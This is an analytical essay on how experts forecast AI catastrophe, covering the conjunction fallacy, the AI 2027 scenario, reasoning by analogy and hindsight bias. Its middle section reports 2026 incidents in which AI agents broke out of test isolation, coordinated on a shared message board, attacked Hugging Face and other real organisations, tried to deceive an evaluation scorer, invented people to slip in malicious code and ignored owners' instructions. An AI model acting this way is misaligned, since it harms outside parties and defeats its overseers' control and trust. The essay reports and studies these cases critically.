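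But concern about cyberattacks predates the headlines. Amodei named them as his biggest near-term worry in 2023, and the Delphi experts put weapons and cyberattacks at the top of their concerns in late 2025. In March 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning officials that Mythos, a model it had not yet released, made large cyberattacks much more likely that year. Anthropic based this warning on what the model could do, before the summer's break-ins had happened.

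Other fears also persisted despite the headlines. The same week in July that the Hugging Face break-in became news, another *Behind the Curtain* column (2026) described biological weapons as the AI leaders' biggest private fear. Kennedy notes that Amodei warned about them again in November. The seven officials Axios interviewed in February 2026 add little evidence of agreement, because the reporters had asked them specifically about cyberattacks.

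Forecasters should change their minds when AI agents break into a company, because it shows that such attacks are possible. But they may count the same evidence several times. Suppose a forecaster gives cyberattacks 30% of the total risk, and the Hugging Face break-in was three times as likely to happen if cyberattacks are the main danger as it was if they aren't. The odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, so she should now give cyberattacks about 56%. If she then reads three more articles about the same break-in and treats each as new evidence, she will reach 97%.

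Something like this may have happened with Curi's report. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprinted it, and Entrepreneur and Digital Trends summarised it, so a reader could find four articles that all depend on one reporter's sources. Curi wrote that a hacker from China had allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, but Digital Trends described a campaign in which "rogue AI agents reportedly hit two banks". This made a case of alleged misuse look like an accident, and more like the disaster people were already expecting.

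The experts therefore have some evidence that the first large disaster is likely to be a cyberattack. The evidence for the six-to-12-month window is weaker, because Curi's sources didn't publicly explain how they arrived at it. The experts broadly agree on the type of accident, but not on whether an AI agent or a criminal would start the attack, or whether it would reach a bank or a waterworks first.

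### Why detail persuades

A forecast that describes a blackout and a halt to banking is easier to picture than a forecast of "a major event", and it may seem more likely for that reason. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year. They asked another group about an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned as many. Every Californian flood is also a North American flood, so the second event can't be more probable, but the second group gave the higher estimate.

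They ran a similar experiment in July 1982 with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations.

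| Event | Average estimate (geometric mean) |
|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% |
| An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% |
| The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |

Adding an invasion to the scenario more than tripled the professionals' average estimate. Tversky and Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for this mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

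The added detail raises people's estimates because it supplies a cause. People estimating the chance of a diplomatic break must think of reasons for one themselves, and may not think of an invasion. The mechanics and students who forgot about starter motors made much the same mistake. Each person in these two experiments saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But in another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people saw both options together. After reading about Linda, a graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student, 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller.

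Other psychologists, including Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer, have objected that people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", in which case the answer about Linda is reasonable. People also make fewer mistakes when they have to say how many people out of 100 fit each description. This objection weakens the claim that people can't reason about probability, but readers of an AI forecast might still mistake a plausible story for a probable one.

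A long story can be improbable even when each step seems likely. Suppose that Hinton's blackout requires six steps. An agent gets into a power company's network, reaches the equipment that controls the grid, cuts the supply to a large area, disables the backups, keeps the power off for days, and thereby stops the banks from trading for a week. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole sequence is

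0.8⁶ ≈ 26%.

Most people who nodded along at every step would probably guess a higher figure.

Multiplication can also produce an estimate that is too low. The 80% for each later step has to reflect what we would learn from the agent's success in the earlier ones. If an agent has already got through the first two defences, the company's security is probably poor, and each remaining step may have a 95% chance of success. The overall probability is then 0.8² × 0.95⁴, or about 52%, which is twice the original 26%. A sceptic can also make almost any event look impossible by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Even if the 26% were accurate, it would cover only this one route to a blackout, and an agent that failed to disable the backups might find another.

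### The *AI 2027* scenario

The best-known detailed forecast of an AI catastrophe is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. It describes several years of AI development, much of it month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its models. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a later model, Agent-4, is working against them, a whistleblower tells the press, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the committee slows development and people keep control, although a small group ends up with enormous power.

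The ending with biological weapons depends on at least six things. AI has to speed up research as fast as the story says, the spies' theft has to succeed, Agent-4 has to have harmful goals, its behaviour has to leak to the public, the committee has to carry on anyway, and the AI systems have to choose a biological weapon. With a generous 80% for each, the chance of this exact story is again about 26%. But AI might still kill everyone without the theft or the leak. Removing those two steps raises the figure to 0.8⁴, or 41%, and allowing for other weapons would raise it further. Showing that the spies would probably fail therefore refutes part of the plot but makes little difference to the danger.

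Kokotajlo and his co-authors reply to this kind of criticism that their scenario is one illustration among many possible ones. They admit that nobody can predict such events in detail, and compare the task to predicting the course of a third world war. They wrote a concrete story because it made them confront questions that a general discussion would have let them avoid, such as who would be in the room when the committee met. They also offered prizes for alternative scenarios. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's median date for the most important advances was 2028, not the year in the title.

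This is a good defence of writing scenarios, and it is consistent with the arithmetic. But readers are likely to remember the spies and the biological weapons better than the warning that events could go differently. Reading several incompatible scenarios would probably protect them better than the warning does, because a reader can't believe all of them. The race ending of *AI 2027* and Hinton's forecast would make a useful pair. A government that prepared for the first would invest in detecting new pathogens, and one that prepared for the second would buy generators and keep offline copies of bank records.

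## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 compare with earlier warnings

None of the AI incidents of 2026 was a catastrophe. They caused no known deaths, and the most famous one exposed some credentials and private data at a software company. But we can use them to test how well researchers foresaw such accidents, because AI agents harmed outsiders in ways their developers did not intend, and researchers had published warnings for ten years that this could happen.

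### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof that it had broken in. OpenAI switched off its usual safety filters to see everything the agents could do, and tried to seal them off from the internet and from one another. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

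OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes tens of thousands of agents working in parallel. Some agents that were stuck discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared internal service. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. One agent handed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer then gave out hundreds of assignments. Agents with little budget left agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the results.

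On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. Over the next three days, about 700 agents took part in an attack on the company, running their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloading four private collections of code. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task but expected it to help the group. The attack faded after a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why.

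Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked another company mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Fortune (2026) said in July that they were after the answers, and OpenAI's report still describes the attack as a search for solutions. But the agents had little need to steal the flags, because they had worked out how to calculate them within hours of making contact. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness, and they wanted to get around that check. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flags.

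The investigators' explanation fits the evidence better, though different agents may have had different aims. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, used data that OpenAI supplied, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of the agents involved, and the investigators say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

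### Other incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data.

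Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run had the same independent risk, there would be a 65% chance of no break-ins in a batch of 10,000.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, disclosed a case of its own in August. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most during a sustained effort by a single agent. That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's rate of 8% can't be compared with Anthropic's much lower rate, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted failed attempts.

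There may be many more cases. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, most of them probably minor. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these cases public. No court has tested the claim, and the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. If the allegation is right, outside forecasters could learn from only about a third of these early warnings.

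### What the earlier documents described

Three documents show what well-informed people expected at different times. The oldest, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes reward hacking. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision. The agents that tried to deceive ExploitGym's scorer did much the same thing. The paper does not describe agents that organise themselves and attack an outside company.

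OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to the events in one respect, because it tracks whether models can carry out cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. But a model with "High" abilities needs many of the framework's safeguards only before deployment, while a model with "Critical" abilities also needs them during development. The July test was itself dangerous, but the framework treats testing mainly as a way to discover danger.

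The *International AI Safety Report*, written by Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts and published in February 2026, five months before the attack, warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in evaluations. It also said that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a "loss of control", which it defined as a system operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The July attack doesn't contradict this, since Hugging Face locked the agents out and OpenAI later shut the models down. But a reader who overlooked this narrow definition could easily have been too reassured.

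| Level | What the documents foresaw | What they did not foresee | What people knew but did not act on in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident class | Agents cheat, exceed their instructions or carry out cyberattacks | One accident combines all of these during a safety test | AISI knew that open internet access carried a risk, and had accepted it for weaker models |
| Mechanism | An agent tampers with the measure of its own success | More than a thousand agents with separate tasks pool their efforts | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in May |
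| Accident sequence | None | Agents misjudge the scorer, find exposed credentials and break into another company to study the scoring | OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network activity to the same test on 27 June |
| Time and place | None | Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July 2026 | None |

The second column contains almost nothing more specific than a mechanism, as one would expect of documents meant to cover whole fields of risk. The entry about pooled effort needs a qualification, because Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that agents might collude. They did not predict a message board, but their warning gave readers a reason to look for one.

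Later warnings were somewhat more specific. METR reported in May 2026 on how leading companies' agents behaved. According to URIBurner's summary of that work, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Developers could therefore expect cheating from agents on long, hard tasks, but they could not tell from this whom it would harm. Even specialists did not foresee everything that happened. After reading the evidence, one of the three investigators published an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

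### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had the best information about how the accident unfolded. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents to upload a file it needed. By 26 May agents were using their notes to help one another reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. OpenAI's responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which the agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

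The agents' activity then overloaded the shared service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the routes it knew about, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the message board or its importance, although its responders had identified the board more than a week earlier.

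Babcock & Wilcox also failed to act on a precursor, but it had 18 months between the Davis-Besse incident and Three Mile Island. The June alarm came two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's servers. A company may therefore have only days to recognise a precursor and act on it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. It also claims that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI designed the expanded monitoring after it knew what to look for. The responders may have seen many alarms that led to nothing, and nobody in June could have known that the agents would turn to Hugging Face in particular. But the responders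 did not need to know this to stop the run, because they already had evidence that the agents were breaking the rules of the test, and a pause would have caused little disruption compared with what followed.

### Warnings that fit almost anything

In November 2026 technical failures disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry thought "SI", or superintelligence, might be responsible. Mullin added that he was 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks. The known causes were ordinary faults, with a router installation disrupting the FAA, a software bug JPMorgan, and a network capacity problem Microsoft. People who had warned that AI would disrupt vital systems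 could still have taken the news as confirmation.

A match between a warning and a later event is impressive only if the warning could easily have failed to match. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to understand the danger or to be guessing, and is always right if they understand it. If the warning is so vague that some event would fit it in 95% of years, a match raises the chance that the forecaster understands the danger from 50% to only 51%. If a guess had only a 5% chance of coming true, a match raises that chance to 95%.

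The warning that "AI agents may escape human control" is fairly vague. It fits the attack on Hugging Face and the fake identities in AISI's test, but it would also have fit many events that never happened. The 2016 account of reward hacking deserves more credit because it specifies a mechanism. It would have been wrong about the July attack if the agents had targeted Hugging Face to steal money, or because training had made them malicious. Investigators found instead that the agents were trying to pass a test by deceiving its scorer. But reward hacking is a flexible idea, and someone determined to find it could describe most misbehaviour by a trained system as a way of earning reward.

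### Ordinary mistakes or a new kind of failure

A safety inspector who knew nothing about AI would recognise many of the causes. Anthropic and its contractor misunderstood each other about an internet connection. AISI's instructions led some agents to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI set impossible tasks by accident and gave many agents the same credentials for a shared service. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description suits the company, since a connection is easier to fix than a model's behaviour, but the incidents could not have happened without the open connection.

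The mistake alone did not determine the outcome, because the models responded to the same kind of mistake in different ways. In all four runs that attacked one company, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not. An unreleased research model broke into a real company's application but stopped when it realised what it had done. Three cases are too few to rank the models. AISI likewise found that bad instructions did not fully explain its case, because agents broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

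A fault tree would join these two causes with an AND gate, because the harm required both a gap in the test's defences that let an agent reach outsiders and an agent that would use it. Removing either would have prevented most of these incidents. The two causes aren't independent, though, because a persistent agent searches for gaps. In July, OpenAI's agents also exploited previously unknown software flaws, which could be called "misconfiguration" only if the word covered every imperfect defence.

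An October case separates the two causes further, because researchers set the impossible task deliberately. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes an experiment in which the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the benchmark. Some tried to access confidential records, and others posed as Epoch's staff. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Researchers by then understood the mechanism well enough to provoke it deliberately, but the agents still targeted a real organisation.

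More recent reports involve products in everyday use. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to get into apps on employees' accounts at NewCore, a security company. None of the attempts gained access to employee data. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. NewCore sells protection against AI agents, so it has a reason to publicise such cases, and badly designed permissions may be partly to blame. But these agents were working for ordinary employees, not taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise.

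## How reasoning by analogy works, and how the choice of disaster changes the forecast

The agent break-ins of 2026 are the closest precedents for a larger AI accident, but they did too little damage to show what a catastrophe would look like. People who try to picture one usually reason from a disaster in another field. Someone who has been reading about nuclear reactors will probably expect a different accident from someone who has been reading about stock markets, even if both know the same facts about AI.

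### What makes an analogy a good argument

Someone reasoning by analogy notices that a familiar case (the source) resembles a less familiar one (the target), and concludes that the target shares another feature of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. In 1785 Reid observed that other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabited them.

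In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in a table, with a column for the source and a column for the target. Labelled with terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes, the table for Earth and Mars looks like this:

| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy: known similarities | Orbits the sun, turns on its axis, has a moon | Orbits the sun, turns on its axis, has two moons |
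| Negative analogy: known differences | Thick air, oceans | Thin air, no oceans |
| Neutral analogy: not known to be shared | Has life | Unknown |

The conclusion of the argument always comes from the bottom row. Subtracting the number of differences from the number of similarities is a poor way to judge the argument's strength, because many similarities have nothing to do with the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", among lines. That similarity gives us no reason to think that lines of equal length gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

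Hesse therefore required the known similarities to be causally connected to the predicted feature in the source case. The moons in Reid's analogy are relevant only if moons help to sustain life. Hesse also rejected an analogy if the two cases were known to differ in something essential to that connection.

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a different standard, which she called structure mapping. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a likeness between systems of relations, whether or not the things in them look alike. A wire doesn't look like a water pipe, but voltage drives a current through one much as pressure drives water through the other. Relations that form a connected system, especially a chain of causes, count for more than isolated ones. Mars and Earth both have reddish deserts, but this is a surface feature. The match would be much better if, on both planets,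 sunlight warmed the ground, the warmth kept water liquid, and the water sustained life.

A close structural match can still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars is freezing today, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life harder to sustain, so ancient Mars was the more promising place for it.

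In 2010, Paul Bartha published a test that deals with this problem. An analogy passes only if the source has a known link between the shared features and the predicted one, and no known difference breaks that link in the target. Reid's argument from moons fails because he knew of no link between moons and life. An argument from liquid water is stronger because all known life on Earth depends on it. The link could have held on ancient Mars, which had liquid water, but it probably doesn't hold on the Martian surface today.

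Bartha's test is the most useful of the three for judging comparisons with AI, because a critic who applies it has to say which difference matters and why. One argument that fails this test is that AI will have a disaster like a reactor accident because both technologies are powerful, expensive and run by large organisations. Those similarities don't explain why reactors melt down. A better argument would begin with the operators at Three Mile Island, who cut the cooling water because they trusted a misleading reading. Staff who judge an AI agent by its own account of what it is doing could make the same mistake. This comparison shows only that staff might promptly do the wrong thing, and gives no reason to expect anything like a radiation leak.

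An analogy can show that a form of accident deserves investigation, but even a good one can't establish how likely that form is. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. He knew that pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity and asked whether it would attract lightning too. He had no causal explanation, so his argument would have failed Hesse's test, but he claimed only that the idea was worth trying: "Let the experiment be made." People who compare AI with past disasters can seldom run an experiment to check, and nobody has found an acceptable rule for turning a list of similarities into a probability.

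### How people choose analogies

People are more likely to recall a past case when it looks like the current one on the surface than when the two share only a causal structure. Gentner describes an experiment in which participants argued for a course of action in an invented situation with the same underlying structure as a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also looked like the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when only the structure matched. People get better at spotting structural matches as they gain expertise in a subject, but a machine learning researcher may have no particular expertise in accidents.

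Surface details can also change what people recommend. Thomas Gilovich reported three experiments in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). In one, 42 political science students advised on a hypothetical international crisis. Some read a version with small reminders of the Second World War, others a version with reminders of Vietnam. Refugees fled in railway boxcars in the first, for example, and in small boats in the second. The means of escape had no bearing on what the United States ought to do, but students who read the Second World War version were more inclined to recommend intervention. In the other two experiments, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players more highly when the descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

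These small experiments used invented people and events, about which nobody had a settled opinion. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) tested whether history lessons change predictions about real events. In its first two experiments, some participants read that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had helped to cause the Second World War, and others read that appeasement at Munich in 1938 had. They then read a made-up newspaper article that described American policy in the nuclear talks with Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory. In the first experiment, people who read about a conciliatory policy were pessimistic on average if they had just read about Munich, and optimistic if they had just read about Versailles.

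The results varied, and the average effect across all four experiments was only 0.08 standard deviations. With a difference that small, a random person from the more pessimistic group would be gloomier than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Among people who knew less about the current situation, the effect was 0.24 standard deviations, which raises the 52% to 57%. Most voters and officials know little about how AI systems fail, so comparisons may sway them more easily than they sway people who follow the subject closely.

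Leaders also reason from history, though it is hard to tell whether they do so before or after making up their minds. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines this question through the decisions that took the United States into the Vietnam War in 1965. Officials who thought of Korea expected American troops to save South Vietnam as they had saved South Korea. George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed sending troops, thought of Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954. Khong concluded that these comparisons influenced policy, especially the one with Korea. He argued that it helps explain why President Johnson sent troops but avoided the kind of attack on North Vietnam that might have brought China into the war, as had happened in Korea in 1950.

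Politicians also often invoke a historical lesson to sell a policy they already favour for other reasons, according to E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations*. Some evidence suggests this works. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) surveyed 4,444 Americans about imaginary foreign policy decisions. When the president justified a decision with a historical analogy, approval of the strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher than when the president didn't use one. Analogies persuaded people more than appeals to gut feeling, but no more than other reasoned justifications such as expert advice.

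A politician or chief executive who wants support for an AI policy can therefore gain from naming a famous disaster, even if it isn't the closest match. An honest speaker may also choose a poor comparison. Blair and colleagues cite the historian Ernest May, who found in 1973 that policymakers tend to rely on the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it fits.

### Why past disasters look foreseeable

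Anyone who learns about an accident from a book already knows how it ended. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on how knowing the outcome of an event affects judgment. He gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to estimate how likely each of several outcomes had been. He told some of them which outcome had occurred, but this information was sometimes false.

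In Fischhoff's experiments, people who were told that an outcome had occurred judged it to have been more likely all along, even if the report was false. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account were important. They were mostly unaware of the effect. When Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they hadn't been told, they overestimated how much they would have known and how much other people had known. Psychologists now call this hindsight bias.

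Hindsight bias makes the lost warning at Babcock & Wilcox and OpenAI's alarm of 27 June 2026 look more obvious than they probably did to the staff who dealt with them. A person who learns from such histories that disasters come with obvious warnings may expect the same of an AI disaster and feel safe as long as no warning stands out. The best protection against this bias is to read what people wrote before the accident, including the warnings that turned out to be wrong.

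Histories of disaster have a further bias, because historians choose their subjects from the technologies that went wrong. Imagine that experts warn about 100 new technologies. The developers of 70 ignore the warnings, and 10 of those technologies cause disasters. The developers of the other 30 heed the warnings, and their technologies cause none. A historian who studies only the 10 disasters will find ignored warnings every time, and may conclude that ignoring a warning almost always ends badly, though it did so in only 10 of 70 cases, or about 14%. Heeding the warnings was still wise, but the historian's sample makes the danger of ignoring them look seven times as large as it was.

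Genetic engineering is a real case that such a historian would leave out. In the 1970s some biologists feared that it would produce a new epidemic, and no such epidemic is known to have come from their experiments. That doesn't prove the fear was baseless, because the biologists also took precautions, and historians can't rerun the past without them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes that the philosopher Toby Ord acknowledges this limitation in his work on the atomic bomb.

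Drawing analogies from the best-known disasters also affects the form of accident people expect. A famous disaster usually has a date, a place and photographs. Harm that builds up slowly across a whole population has none of these, so it is less likely to come to mind when people imagine an AI catastrophe.

### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an event can differ between them. An insurer might find that 2% of 45-year-old women crash their cars in a given year, compared with 6% of sports car owners and 3% of villagers. These figures can all be correct, but they give three different estimates for a 45-year-old woman who lives in a village and owns a sports car. The insurer could look only at drivers who share all three traits, but might find just four, too few for a reliable estimate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which class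 to use the reference class problem.

Nuclear analysts had to decide whether a French gas-cooled reactor belonged in a count of core melts. AI forecasters have a harder decision, which is whether to compare AI with nuclear accidents at all. *Thinking Through Historical Analogies*, a study of how people made sense of the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes comparisons within a domain from those between domains. Comparing COVID-19 with the 1918 influenza pandemic stays within a domain. Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, crossed domains when he said that ventilators were to the pandemic what bombs were to the Second World War. Since AI has never caused a catastrophe, any comparison with a past catastrophe has to cross domains.

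A forecast about AI can depend on which past technology or event AI is compared with. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares it with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and fifty years of computing. The nuclear comparison leads him to warn of irreversible catastrophes, such as agents that escape control. The Industrial Revolution leads him to expect long-run growth after a turbulent period of job losses, and computing leads him to expect a few dominant companies and less privacy. Makrehchi thinks all three comparisons are valid at once. That is reasonable for a technology with so many uses, but a government can't tell from them which of these problems it will face first.

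The same thing happens when all the sources are technological failures. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made in Canada, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died. One cause was a software fault. If an operator corrected a mistake in the settings within about eight seconds, the machine could fire its full-strength beam without the parts that should have spread it out. An older model had a similar fault, but mechanical safeguards kept it from hurting anyone. The designers left those safeguards out of the Therac-25 because they trusted the software. When patients first complained, the manufacturer insisted that an overdose was impossible. If AI follows this pattern, a hidden fault will injure a few people at a time, in one hospital after another, until somebody connects the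 cases.

The Flash Crash took place on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. According to American regulators, a large investor used a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock market futures at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the investor's program sold even faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, before a five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the slide, and most prices recovered within the hour. Other analysts have disputed how much the investor's program mattered, and prosecutors later partly blamed a trader in London who had placed large numbers of fake orders. If AI follows this pattern, systems that each do what their owners want will react to one another and cause enormous losses within minutes.

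Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in the late 1920s to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, and manufacturers later used them in aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning every spring, by far more than anyone had predicted. If AI follows this pattern, products that pass every safety test will do harm that builds up for decades before anyone measures it.

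All three forecasts are plausible, and Bartha's test helps to show where each one applies.

| Source | Known link in the source | AI system it might fit | Difference that could break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | A software fault injures patients because nothing else checks the software | A model that checks prescriptions | A developer with records from every hospital could spot the pattern sooner |
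| Flash Crash | Fast programs react to one another, and each reaction makes the next one larger | Agents that buy and sell for rival companies | Many agents work more slowly than trading programs, so people may have time to step in |
| CFCs | A product that is safe to use does harm in a place where nobody is measuring | A chatbot that millions of children use for homework | CFCs stay in the air for decades, but a company can withdraw a chatbot in a day |

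The difference in the last row may not completely break the link, because withdrawing the chatbot wouldn't give a generation of children the skills they had never learned.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "AI" as one thing. Two people who argue about whether AI is more like the Therac-25 or the Flash Crash may be thinking of different products. Once they name the products, they could agree on the comparison, but they would still disagree about which product will cause the first large disaster.

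### The claim that AI is different

Every past case differs from AI in some way, so a forecaster might ignore them all. *But AI is Different* (AgentMa🔸, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who fear an AI catastrophe often do this. For example, a sceptic may point out that people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, and so might control AI systems too. The usual reply is that slaves had broadly human goals and limited power, while a superintelligent system would be more capable and more alien.

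That reply may be right, but AgentMa🔸 objects to using such replies against every precedent. If a sceptic mentions a practical obstacle, the believer answers that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round it. Nobody has specified the future system in any detail, so the believer can say it differs from each past case in whatever way is needed. No observation then counts against the danger. According to AgentMa🔸, this explains why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk at 1% or 50%.

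A person who dismisses every precedent can throw away a lot of evidence. Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that AI will cause a catastrophe, then considers five independent precedents. The outcome of each is twice as likely if AI is manageable as if AI is catastrophic. Together they lower the odds of catastrophe from 1:1 to 1:32, so the estimate should fall to about 3%, but a person who calls all five irrelevant stays at 50%.

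Sceptics can make the same mistake. Someone who starts at 1% and considers five precedents that point the other way just as strongly should end up at about 24%. If they dismiss reactor accidents because AI is only software, and software accidents because AI isn't ordinary software, they will stay at 1%. Real precedents are seldom independent and nobody knows their exact weights, but it is hard to defend giving all of them zero weight.

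AgentMa🔸 goes further and claims that philosophical arguments predict the world badly. The post's main example is a passage by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about Russian revolutionaries, who argued fiercely over "the working class" versus "the people" and missed what later mattered most for economic growth. AgentMa🔸 adds that historians still disagree about why slavery ended, so arguments about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable. This is a good reason for humility, but one group of revolutionaries is too little evidence to show how often such arguments fail. If people can't predict an unprecedented system by argument, they also can't be confident that it will be manageable.

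A reader, Vivek S, replied that history can't answer some of the questions. Electricity and television didn't automate all mental work, but it is much clearer how AI could, so their history is weak evidence about whether AI will. This is a fair use of "AI is different", because Vivek S names the difference and explains why it affects the conclusion, as Bartha would ask.

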